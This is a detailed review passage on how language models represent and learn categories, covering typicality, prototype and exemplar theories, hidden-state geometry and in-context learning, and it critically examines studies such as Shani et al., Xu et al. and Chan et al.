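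The choice of concepts probably makes people look slightly more consistent than they are. Tools and reptiles are so different that much of the variation in distance is the gap between the two groups, which any sensible method will find. Agreement of 96 percent is therefore weaker evidence that people order the lizards consistently.

GPT-3 is also several generations old, and GPT-4's results with books and tweets show that later models can use a rating scale. But those high correlations are between GPT-4's ratings and people's ratings. They don't measure whether GPT-4's ratings would agree with its own feature lists, or with how it sorts the same items when it isn't asked about typicality.

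## Typicality in models' internal representations

Researchers can look for the source of a typicality gradient in the hidden states of open models. If a model had something like a prototype of *bird*, its representation of robins might lie near the centroid of its bird representations and that of penguins toward the edge.

Two large studies looked for this kind of structure but measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that models group things roughly as people do but miss the typicality gradient within each group. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* that a model's hidden states capture a good deal of how people use concepts, and that comparing items with category averages sorts nine out of ten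 correctly.

### Good clusters, weak gradients

Shani and colleagues digitized ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They tested more than 40 models, ranging from BERT-family models with around 300 million parameters to a Qwen model with 72 billion. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it cannot be used on closed models like GPT-5 and Claude.

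For each item, the researchers took the word's static embedding, which is the same wherever the word appears, and its hidden states at every layer when the model read a sentence such as "This is a robin." If the model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

Shani and colleagues first looked at categories. They ran the k-means algorithm on the lists, giving it no labels, only the number of groups to form. K-means places that many centers in the space, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They then compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The average was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60, matching or beating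 models a hundred times its size.

The first of these averages is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which lists much lower static scores for individual models. The highest is 0.29, and most of the Llama and Qwen scores are below 0.1. The models' clusters probably match human categories better than chance, but the exact figures are less certain.

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a model's representations of each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". These representations are lists of numbers, and cosine similarity depends on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Shani and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and the human ratings. The table gives results for a few of the models. Word2Vec is a program from 2013 that gives each word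 one fixed list of numbers. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions, and they used only its text half.

| Model | Static embedding: Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg | Best clustering layer: Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 | (one layer only) | | |
| CLIP text encoder (B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
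| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Phi-2 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

Most of the models that generate text, such as Llama and Qwen, had correlations below 0.15. BERT's 0.38, the figure Shani and colleagues quote in their main text, comes from the smallest of the three sets, with 48 items. Word2Vec did better than nearly all the newer models. The correlations were also weak when Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

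In most models, typicality was weaker at the layer that clustered categories best than in the static embedding. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, where the layers that best separate categories preserve the least structure within them. The evidence is weaker than they imply, because they compared only two layers per model, and a few models, including Phi-2, mostly showed the opposite pattern.

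They also followed OLMo-7B through 57 versions saved during training. The match between its clusters and human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. After that the match improved slowly, while the layer that matched best moved from the 29th to the 23rd.

### The compression measure

Shani and colleagues explain the weak gradients by saying that models compress more than people do. To measure this they score any grouping of items with

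L = I(X; C) + β · D

I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. With eight items, this is 0 bits for one big cluster, 1 bit for two clusters of four, and 3 bits for eight clusters of one. D is the average squared distance between an item and the centroid of its cluster, and β sets how much D counts (it was 1 in the paper). Large clusters lower I(X; C) but raise D, so a low L means a good compromise between the two.

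Shani and colleagues found that the models' k-means clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters they tried. They conclude that models are optimized for statistical efficiency, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve more meaning and help with flexible reasoning.

This comparison is biased against the human categories because k-means chooses its clusters to make D small. The human categories are only lists of words, without coordinates, so their D also has to be computed in a model's space. Suppose four items lie on a line at 0, 2, 10 and 12. K-means would group 0 with 2 and 10 with 12, which gives D = 1 and L = 2. If people group 0 with 10 and 2 with 12, because of what the items are used for, D is 25 and L is 26. The human categories would score worse in much the same way even if the models compressed very little. L also had no clear relation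 to ability. Across 13 models, its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was −0.20, which is well within chance for so few models.

### Concepts from descriptions

Xu and colleagues used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and supplies the word. The prompt contained some examples, each with a description, an arrow and the right word, followed by a new description and an arrow. After "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", the model should write "moon". One reason for using descriptions instead of isolated words is that a word like "bat" has two meanings, and a single list of numbers for it would have to cover both.

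Xu and colleagues mainly used LLaMA3-70B, released in 2024, and took most of their concepts from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. The model gave the right word for 80 percent of the descriptions after one example and 89 percent after 24. They took the model's representation of a concept to be its hidden state in the second-to-last layer at the final arrow, just before it wrote its answer.

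The examples in the prompt changed these states but mostly preserved the similarities between them. Xu and colleagues calculated the similarity of every pair of concepts after 120 examples and again after 24, and the two sets correlated at 0.97. Even after one example, the correlation was 0.80. This is some evidence against Suresh and colleagues' suggestion that language models may lack a stable conceptual core.

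For the category test, they dropped subcategories, very small categories, and concepts that belonged to more than one category, which left 962 concepts in 23 categories such as animals and food. They took out one concept at a time, averaged the hidden states of the remaining members of each category, and assigned the concept to the category with the nearest average. With 48 examples in the prompt, this method matched the category people had given for 90.87 percent of concepts. Assigning concepts by their nearest neighbors among the individual members was correct for 87.46 percent.

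They also tested whether the hidden states could reproduce human ratings of particular features, such as how large or dangerous various animals are. For each feature they put two extreme cases in the prompt, for example a whale and an ant for size, and subtracted the ant's hidden state from the whale's to get a direction that runs from small to large. They placed the other animals along this direction and compared the order with people's ratings. The correlation was above 0.5 in 48 of the 52 combinations of category and feature. Because the extreme cases might have raised the correlations, they repeated the analysis without them. The correlation was still above 0.5 in 47 of the 52, with a median of 0.80.

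The hidden states matched people less well on overall similarity. When people picked which of three objects didn't belong, the hidden states predicted 52 percent of their choices. Guessing would get 33 percent, and the limit is about 68 percent because people disagree with each other. Errors were most common when people had chosen by color, followed by texture, and a model trained only on text has little chance to learn either.

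### How much of the conflict is real

Both studies found that the members of a category lie near each other in a model's representation space. Their findings about the structure inside categories seem to conflict, but Xu and colleagues tested features such as size, speed and danger, not typicality. A model could order animals perfectly by size without ordering them from typical to atypical.

The methods also differ in what they can detect. Xu and colleagues looked along one direction, chosen using two examples and a prompt about the relevant feature. Shani and colleagues used cosine similarity to "bird", which combines all the dimensions, including those that reflect word frequency, spelling or grammar. A typicality gradient along one direction could easily be obscured by the other dimensions. If Shani and colleagues had subtracted "penguin" from "robin" and placed the other birds along the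 resulting direction, they might have found a stronger gradient.

There are also good reasons to think that the information is somewhere inside at least some models. GPT-4's typicality ratings of books and tweets matched people's well when researchers simply asked for them, and it must have computed those ratings from its hidden states. (GPT-4 is closed, so nobody outside OpenAI can run the geometric test on it.)

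Another possible explanation is that a category's name is a poor stand-in for its center. Suppose three birds lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, so their centroid is at 2. If the word "bird" is at 5, because people use it in different sentences from the names of particular birds, then the bird at 3 is closest to the name, but the bird at 2 is the most central. A prototype model makes its prediction from the center. It is unclear which measure Shani and colleagues used, since their main text describes similarity to the category name but their appendix captions describe similarity to the centroid.

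Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024) provide the best check on this in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* They tried representing each category by its name and by the average of its members, got comparable results, and reported the version with averages. Over 27 categories, the mean correlation with human typicality ranged from 0.09 for XLNet to 0.43 for MiniLM, a small model built to compare sentences. GloVe, which like Word2Vec gives each word one fixed list of numbers, reached 0.42. Using the average instead of the name therefore probably doesn't bring models much closer to human typicality. However, the human data came from naming tasks, which partly reflect how familiar an item is, and the study didn't test the hidden states of text generators like Llama, where Shani and colleagues found the weakest results.

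Vemuri and colleagues ran the same test on vision models, using pictures of each item with the background removed in most categories. The vision models did much worse, with mean correlations between 0.01 and 0.15. Measurement problems may partly explain this. For birds in one vision model, the correlation ranged from −0.25 to 0.47 across 100 random selections of one picture per bird. Combining MiniLM with AlexNet, a vision model from the early 2010s, gave 0.50, the best result in the study. But they fitted each combination to the human data, and as they point out, adding a second predictor can't make such a fit worse. CLIP scored 0.41 on words and 0.27 on pictures.

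Context probably explains more of the difference. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used linear probes to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or pleasant people find them, from the hidden states of ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. They extracted each word's hidden state in three ways: from the word alone, from a question about its meaning, and as an average over 50 sentences that contained it. All 58 properties were easier to recover with context, and the 50 sentences worked better than the question. The final layer never gave the best results. This evidence is indirect because typicality wasn't among the properties, but it suggests that a study might reach a different conclusion if it extracted hidden states another way.

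The context that Shani and colleagues gave their models, "This is a robin", contains almost no information about robins. They also took the hidden state at the word itself, where a text generator's task is to predict what comes after "robin", which might be a period. Xu and colleagues took it at the arrow, where the model needed to have identified the thing described. The descriptions may also have helped simply because dictionary definitions often mention the category, and a description of a robin that includes the word "bird" makes the category easy to recover.

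Researchers could settle this question by taking hidden states from descriptions in context, as Xu and colleagues did, and comparing their distances from the centroid with Rosch's ratings. None of these studies did both.

### Is a centroid a prototype?

In LLaMA3-70B, averages sorted 33 more of the 962 concepts correctly than neighbors did, a difference of about three percentage points. Xu and colleagues say that the hidden states support categorization under both the prototype and exemplar views, and they don't conclude from this difference that the model has prototypes.

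The test also didn't directly compare the two psychological theories. Unlike the GCM, a nearest-neighbor rule uses only the closest cases, so an unusual one can more easily distort its result. The test also used both rules to predict the categories that people had assigned. To learn which rule describes the model, we would need to know which better predicts the model's own decisions, especially its mistakes. Removing ambiguous concepts made the theories even harder to tell apart, because prototype and exemplar models mostly agree about clear cases.

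We would expect a tight cluster with a well-defined centroid on either a prototype or an exemplar account, since stored exemplars also have an average. Shani and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not decide between the two accounts. They used Rosch's data because it came in a form they could model.

Inbar and Golan (2025) make a fairer comparison in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, though with pictures. People saw five pictures from one category and chose the most and least typical. Inbar and Golan fitted a prototype model, an exemplar model and a boundary model to the internal representations of each of five vision models. The boundary model draws lines between categories, as the last layer of an ordinary image classifier does. Oddly, it rates pictures far from the boundary as more typical, even if they are nothing like the average member of the category.

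The best of the 15 combinations used a prototype model and predicted 15.3 percent of people's choices, compared with 5 percent for guessing and about 33 percent for predicting one person's choices from other people's. But its lead over the others wasn't consistently larger than chance would produce. When Inbar and Golan simulated answers from any one of the 15, the test easily identified which one had produced them, so the combinations do make different predictions. The more likely problem is that none of them describes people very well. The boundary models were clearly the best at classifying pictures but not at predicting typicality, which is another reason not to infer a system's concept of a category from how well a method sorts its members.

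Researchers can now also use a sparse autoencoder to look inside a model for something like a prototype's list of weighted features. This second, smaller network rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features out of many thousands, and people can often say what a feature stands for. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) repeated the tests of Shani and colleagues with these features. It measured how similar "robin" is to "bird" by the share of active features that the two words have in common. In the paper's main model, Gemma 3 270M, this share had essentially no correlation with human typicality. Ordinary cosine similarity again did poorly.

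Bolik and colleagues also checked whether a noun keeps its features when an adjective comes before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features of "shovel" should remain and those of "yellow" should join them. But between 20 and 60 percent of the noun's features typically disappeared, and adding more adjectives removed more of them. The pattern was similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters. This counts against the simplest picture, in which a model stores a fixed list of features for "shovel" and retrieves it whenever the word appears. It's weaker evidence against prototypes in general, because the study counted only whether a feature was active, not how strongly, and a prototype depends on the features' weights. In the middle layers, over half of the missing features had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them.

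### What can be read out and what the model uses

Researchers computed all of this geometry, but a model doesn't necessarily calculate the average of its hidden states for birds or measure the distance to it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models "do not necessarily draw on these representations during typical text generation."

Some evidence suggests that centroids are related to a model's behavior. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) looked at factual questions and built a centroid for each answer, such as a country, from the hidden states of questions that share that answer. When two models disagreed about a question, each model's hidden state was closer to its centroid for its own answer than to its centroid for the other model's answer on 66 to 88 percent of the questions, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50 percent by chance. The centroids therefore reflect the answer a model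 gives, not only the question. But the questions were about facts such as those concerning films and towns, and nobody has shown the same for category membership.

Other results point to a gap between a model's hidden states and its answers. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared each word's nearest neighbors in a model's hidden states with its nearest neighbors in the model's answers to word-association tasks. On the better of two tasks, the two lists overlapped by 20 percent for the closest five words and 29 percent for the closest 200. The overlap between different models' hidden states was greater, at more than 50 percent.

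The clearest example comes from *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), which borrows an idea from research on speech. People can tell two sounds apart more easily if the sounds fall on different sides of a boundary, such as the one between "b" and "p", than if they differ by the same amount but fall on the same side. Cacioli asked whether something similar happens inside language models where numbers go from one digit to two.

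Cacioli gave six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters sentences containing the numbers from 4 to 20, then compared the distances between their hidden states with two formulas. In the first, the distance between two numbers is the difference between their logarithms. The second adds 1 if only one of the numbers is below 10. Using natural logarithms, 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart under the first formula and 1.11 apart under the second. The second formula fitted better at every main layer in all six models. In the hidden states, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as an ordinary step. The effect was larger at 100 and absent at 15, where the number of digits doesn't change.

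Cacioli then asked the models whether each number had one digit or two. Gemma 2 switched its answer sharply at 10, and Qwen2.5 switched at 11 or 12. Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3.5 never reliably switched. The sixth model was a version of Llama without conversational training, so its answers to such questions meant little. So in most of the models, the geometry bends at a boundary that the model's answers don't correctly identify.

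The failure may come from the question's format rather than a lack of knowledge. Mistral's answers depended mostly on the order of the two options, and Hu and Levy's work suggests that a model can fail a question because of its format. The bend was also somewhat connected to behavior. When Cacioli asked which of two numbers was larger, five of the six models favored one answer more strongly if the numbers were on opposite sides of the boundary.

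It's less clear that the bend reflects a concept. Going from 9 to 10 changes the number of characters, and in most of these models the number of tokens as well. To test a boundary that exists only in meaning, Cacioli used temperatures on either side of the point where people start to say "hot" instead of "cold". None of the models showed a bend there. The boundary between hot and cold is vague and depends on context, so a sharper distinction might give a different result. But if spelling alone can produce what looks like a category boundary, finding a boundary in a model's geometry is weak evidence that the model has the concept.

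Finally, Cacioli tested the effect of changing the hidden states. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe found the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. Cacioli pushed the hidden states along this direction and measured how much the model's preference between two answers changed. The usual preference was about 8, and pushing changed it by 0.62 at layer 5, where the geometry was still forming, by 0.02 at layer 16, and by 0.06 at layer 23, near the point where the geometry was clearest. Random pushes had even smaller effects, so the direction does affect the model's preference, but very little in the layers where a researcher would most naturally look for it. The experiment covered only one model and one task. Still, the probe sorted the numbers perfectly at all the main layers, including those where pushing made almost no difference, so a probe that detects harm or deception could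 be just as accurate without finding anything the model relies on.

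## Teaching transformers new categories

Researchers rarely know which sentences about penguins a model has read, so it's hard for them to tell whether its answer about penguins comes from a summary, from particular remembered sentences or from a definition. Invented categories avoid this problem. If a researcher makes up the word "hib" and decides which things are hibs, they know every example the model has seen and can pick a new item on which different ways of learning give different answers.

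### The partial exposure test

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a test called partial exposure. Every item has two features. The first is A or B, the second is X or W, and only the first predicts the label. The learner sees AX and AW with one label and BW with another, then has to label BX, a new combination.

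In words, the learner might read that a red triangle is a hib, a red square is a hib and a blue square is a fep, and then have to classify a blue triangle.

A rule learner looks for the fewest features that explain the labels. One square is a hib and another is a fep, so shape can't determine the label. Color explains all three examples, so the learner calls the blue triangle a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues say that people typically answer this way.

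An exemplar learner compares the blue triangle with each example on both features. The blue triangle has the same shape as the red triangle, a hib, and the same color as the blue square, a fep. Those similarities are equal, so the learner should choose each label about half the time. With one unit of distance per mismatched feature and c set to 1, the GCM gives "fep" a probability of 0.42, which is close to half. It is slightly lower because the red square adds a little to the total for "hib". If the blue square appears twice as often, to make the two labels equally common, the probability is 0.59.

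The test is less useful for distinguishing prototypes from rules. The average hib is red and halfway between a triangle and a square, which puts it 1.5 units from the blue triangle. The average fep is the blue square, 1 unit away. A prototype model therefore gives "fep" a probability of 0.62. If c rises to 10, the prototype model gives 0.99 and the GCM gives 0.50. A learner that always chooses "fep" is not comparing the item with examples on all their features, but it could be using either a rule or a pair of averages.

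### Weights and prompts

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave this test to transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. They first trained small transformers from scratch on lists of random numbers, so that neither feature was easier to learn than the other. Each input had twelve labeled examples followed by one item to label.

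In the test of in-weights learning, the labels stayed fixed throughout training and irrelevant examples filled the prompt, so the network had to store the labels in its parameters. The network then gave BX the rule's label every time, in all ten training runs.

To test in-context learning, the researchers assigned new labels in every sequence, so the network had to get them from the prompt. During training, the item to be labeled always belonged to a class in the prompt, so both a rule learner and an exemplar learner could do the task. When the researchers put the partial exposure examples in the prompt, the network chose the two labels equally often, as an exemplar learner would. They included a third label, with its own examples, to check that the network wasn't choosing at random.

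Chan and colleagues then tried the test on a language model with 70 billion parameters, using color and shape words with nonsense labels. Because the model might favor color or shape for reasons unrelated to the examples, they also ran a control that left out the third example, so that both features predicted the label equally well. The model favored color in the control. Compared with the control, it followed color more often when the third example showed that color mattered, and shape more often when the example showed that shape mattered. The model was therefore partly rule-based. A 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and a 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly as an exemplar learner would.

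Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains a lot of rule-like structure, and that only larger models pick it up. They trained a small transformer on partial exposure sequences in which the right answer always followed the rule, and it then followed the rule in new sequences. This shows that training can make in-context learning rule-based. It's weak evidence that ordinary text does so, because they trained the network on the test itself. They also couldn't check how the language models generalize from their weights, because they didn't control the training data.

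### Attention and the GCM

A transformer's design gives some reason to expect exemplar behavior in context. Its layers use an operation called attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and two more lists, a key and a value, for each earlier token. The weight of earlier token i is

w_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ exp(q · k_j)

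Here q · k_i is the dot product of the query and the key, which is larger when they are more alike. The sum runs over all the tokens the network can use. The output is the average of the values, weighted by w_i.

Suppose each example is one token, with a value of 1 for a fep and 0 for a hib. The output is then the summed similarity to the feps divided by the summed similarity to all the examples, which is the GCM's formula with exp(q · k) as the similarity. If the dot product counts shared features, the blue triangle scores 1 with the red triangle, 1 with the blue square and 0 with the red square. The output is 2.72 / (2.72 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.42, the same as the GCM's answer above.

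Statisticians have long used a similar method, kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging known cases and giving nearby ones more weight. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) shows that standard attention is kernel regression if the queries and keys all have length 1. Similarity then falls off with the square of the distance, not with the distance itself as in the version of the GCM used here. *Test-time regression* (2025) derives the same result in a different way. Zhao (2023) points out in *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* that, as in the GCM, patterns that occur more often in the prompt can contribute more to the sum.

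Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, studied how a small transformer learns to look up labels in its prompt. They randomly labeled a fixed set of items, then trained the network on sequences in which the last item also appeared earlier with its label. The network could either memorize the labels or find the matching example in the prompt. It memorized the labels when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items and used the prompt when there were far more.

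A simpler model with two parts reproduced this behavior. One part takes a vote among the labels in the prompt, weighted by similarity, and the other memorizes labels and ignores the prompt. The model adds their outputs. Whichever part learns faster comes to predict most of the labels, which leaves the other little to learn. Because the labels were random, there was no rule to find, so this experiment can't show whether a network would tend to learn one.

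Although attention resembles the GCM, its formula alone doesn't guarantee exemplar behavior. A psychologist who uses the GCM chooses the features and fits a few weights, but a transformer learns its queries and keys, so training determines what counts as similar. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) uses a simple form of attention that weights each feature by how well it predicts the outcome, information that comparing the raw features would leave out. If a network learned to ignore shape, the blue triangle would match the blue square perfectly, and with a high enough sensitivity the same formula would give the rule's answer.

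Attention also compares the current token only with others in the same input, not with training examples. If a model has something like a memory of particular birds, it is in the parameters, and this formula doesn't describe it. Real models have many layers, and the later ones compare hidden states that already combine information from several examples.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that even a two-layer transformer can use a prompt in different ways. They trained it on sequences of symbols generated by a fixed set of random processes, where each symbol depended only on the one before it. When the set was large, the network found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predicted from what had followed them. When the set was small, it used the whole prompt to identify the process, then retrieved that process's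 probabilities from its weights. For some sizes in between, it began with the first method and later switched to the second.

The result suggests another explanation for the 70-billion-parameter model's behavior, although these sequences aren't categories. The model may have recognized the examples as a familiar kind of puzzle, sorting by color or by shape, and applied what it had learned about such puzzles in training. A 1-billion-parameter model may be less able to do this.

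### Later tests of the contrast

More recent studies have mostly applied the contrast between weights and prompts to other tasks. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked seven images from A to G and trained small transformers only on neighboring pairs, such as A above B and B above C. They then tested the transformers on pairs further apart.

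Networks that had learned the ranking in their weights usually got these right, and like people, they did better the further apart the images were in the ranking. Networks that read the ranking from the prompt learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. They failed on the more distant pairs unless one of the images was at the end of the ranking. Chan and colleagues found a similar difference, in which networks generalized more broadly from what they had learned in their weights, but compared new items directly with examples when those were in context.

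Geerts and colleagues also improved on the earlier evidence that training can change in-context learning. They first trained a network to fit straight-line relationships from examples in the prompt. The network could then handle the distant pairs in context without any training on rankings. This makes it more plausible that a language model could pick up rule-like habits from text that has nothing to do with colored shapes.

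In language models that people actually use, the contrast can reverse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, built a hierarchy of 110 categories modeled on real animals and objects, but replaced all nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". They wrote 2,200 short documents about these categories and used them to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They either fine-tuned the model on the documents (trained its parameters further) or put a large sample of the documents in its prompt.

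The model generalized better from the prompt, both when reversing "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds" and when inferring that gruds are rony (warm-blooded) because abmes are. But when the documents said only which larger category a category belonged to, the model did poorly at inferring the smaller category's other properties by either method.

This doesn't refute Chan and colleagues, who trained a network from the start and tested whether it ignored an irrelevant feature. The other study gave a model a short round of fine-tuning and tested whether it could reverse a statement. Still, the result means we can't assume that a language model will follow rules for what it learned in training and compare examples for what is in its prompt.

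*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, on the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and decides which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong with them. People use both rules and similarity. Shown only the number 10, they tend to accept nearby numbers and also some that fit a rule, such as multiples of 5 or 10. o1-mini rarely accepted anything but the 10 itself. With three or four examples it generalized by rules, and it showed little of people's tendency to accept numbers close to the examples.

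Bazigaran and Sohn fitted both sets of answers with a statistical model with a setting for how much the player favors rules rather than ranges of numbers. The best-fitting setting was 0.9 for people and 1, the maximum, for o1-mini. But the model fitted o1-mini much less well than it fitted people, so its setting is weak evidence that o1-mini favors rules. A GCM with very high sensitivity would also accept only the number 10, so that response isn't clear evidence of rule-following either. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B generalized less systematically than o1-mini, so language models may not generally favor rules.

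### Fitting prototype and exemplar models to a network

Partial exposure can't cleanly separate prototypes from exemplars, but researchers can compare how well prototype and exemplar models fit a learner's answers. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues did this with a small transformer in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024). They had Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, write around 10,000 sorting tasks, such as telling healthy from unhealthy foods by their sodium, fat and protein. They trained the transformer on the numbers and labels from these tasks.

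This network can only predict which category a list of numbers belongs to. It is never given words, so it is not a language model. It learned only the statistical patterns in tasks that a language model wrote, for example that some features are correlated and only a few matter.

Jagadish and colleagues tested the network on a 1998 experiment by Smith and Minda, the critics of the 5–4 structure, in which people repeatedly sorted 14 items with six features each. A prototype model fitted people's answers better for the first five blocks of trials, and an exemplar model fitted better after that. The exemplar model fitted the network's answers better from the second block. A later version of the work, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025), reports that the two models fitted the network's answers about equally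 well at the start.

The training tasks seem to matter. Jagadish and colleagues trained a comparison network on artificial tasks with straight-line boundaries between categories, and the prototype and exemplar models fitted it about equally well throughout. But the exemplar model also had an advantage in this experiment, because no straight line separates the experiment's categories. A prototype model therefore gets some of the 14 items wrong however long it trains, so any learner that masters them all will look more like an exemplar learner. The exemplar model's better fit may partly reflect how quickly the network learned.

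In the same experiment, Claude 2's answers were entirely exemplar-based after the second block. In a separate experiment, Claude 2 had more trouble learning a category defined by a combination of two features, such as "black triangles and white squares", than categories that have a simple rule with exceptions. People learn the combination more easily. We would expect Claude 2's result from a learner that relies on similarity, because most of an item's closest neighbors in the combination category have the other label. Claude 2 was far more capable than the 70-billion-parameter model that Chan and colleagues tested, so a larger or better model isn't necessarily more rule-based on every task.

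### A rule is not a theory

Even if a model always followed the rule in the partial exposure test, that wouldn't be evidence for the theory account. "Blue things are feps" is a sparse rule, meaning that it uses few features. It is closer to a classical definition than to a theory, because it doesn't explain why feps are blue or predict what else would change if one weren't.

Suppose someone paints a hib blue. A person who knows only the rule will now call it a fep. A person who believes that something inside hibs makes them red will probably say it's still a hib, just as children say the altered skunk is still a skunk. Both would give the same answer about the blue triangle, so the partial exposure test can't distinguish them.

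Mun and colleagues came closer to testing this difference. Someone who knows only that airplanes are fast has no reason to treat airplanes with strong engines differently from red airplanes. Someone who knows that engines make airplanes fast should expect more speed from strong engines and less from broken ones. For 199 pairs of a category and a feature, they measured the probability that the open Pythia and OLMo 3 models assigned to words like "fast" after phrases like these.

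A helpful detail, such as strong engines, made the feature more probable than in the plain statement for 82 percent of pairs in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, but for only 50 percent in the largest, OLMo 3 32B. Models of every size did little better than chance at giving the feature a lower probability after a damaging detail than after an irrelevant one. Mun and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have memorized the plain statements.

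To control the examples, the researchers also trained a 68-million-parameter model on children's stories that mentioned two invented groups, poor "valins" and fast "pezzdens". When the stories only repeated the plain rule, such as that valins are poor, the model kept to it after irrelevant details in 90 percent of comparisons, but a helpful detail raised the feature's probability in only 3 percent. When the stories instead described conditions that strengthened or weakened the feature, a helpful detail raised its probability in 62 percent of comparisons, but the model kept to the rule after irrelevant details in only 35 percent. A mixture of all the kinds of statement gave the best overall score, though only by a few percentage points.

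The 62 percent doesn't establish that the model had begun to form a theory, because it might have learned only that certain phrases go with "fast". The model also rarely distinguished a feature that circumstances had weakened from one that the sentence had ruled out. An airplane with a broken engine might still be fast, unlike a slow one. But the model gave "fast" a higher probability after the broken engine than after "slow" in at most 13 percent of comparisons, whichever stories Mun and colleagues trained it on.

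## Tracing category judgments to training data

In their experiment with valins and pezzdens, Mun and colleagues chose the training text for their small model. Nobody controls the training text of a full-sized language model this closely, but if the text is public, researchers can give it to a simple psychological model and check whether that model makes the same judgments as the language model.

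### Pepulativity or pepulativeness

*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) traced language models' choices between two word endings to their training data. English turns many adjectives into nouns by adding -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able usually take -ity (availability) and adjectives in -ish take -ness (selfishness). Adjectives in -ive and -ous are less predictable, as "sensitivity" and "aggressiveness" show.

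They studied GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, because its training text, the Pile, is public. They took every adjective in the Pile that has one of these four endings and a matching noun in -ity or -ness, and gave the adjective-noun pairs to two psychological models.

One was a rule learner, the Minimal Generalization Learner. It starts from pairs like "active" and "activity" and merges pairs that share sounds into broader rules, such as "after -tive, add -ity". It scores each rule by how often the rule holds, and lowers the score if the rule is based on few words. For a new adjective, it applies the highest-scoring rule that fits. The other was the GCM, which used the pairs as its stored examples.

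There were two versions of each. The first counted every distinct word once, which linguists call type frequency. The second counted every occurrence, which they call token frequency, so a word that appears a thousand times had a thousand times the weight. (A token in this sense is one occurrence of a whole word, not one of the word pieces that a language model reads.)

Hofmann and colleagues then generated 50 adjectives for each ending, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", none of which appear in the Pile. They used 12 prompts to measure which of the two nouns GPT-J gave a higher probability. The table shows the share of GPT-J's choices that each psychological model matched.

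| Ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | GCM, distinct words | GCM, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

All four models always chose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish, so the regular endings couldn't distinguish between them. If all the similar cases agree, copying them gives the same result as following a rule. Much of the earlier evidence that language models learn rules has the same weakness, because it came from regular grammar, such as subject-verb agreement.

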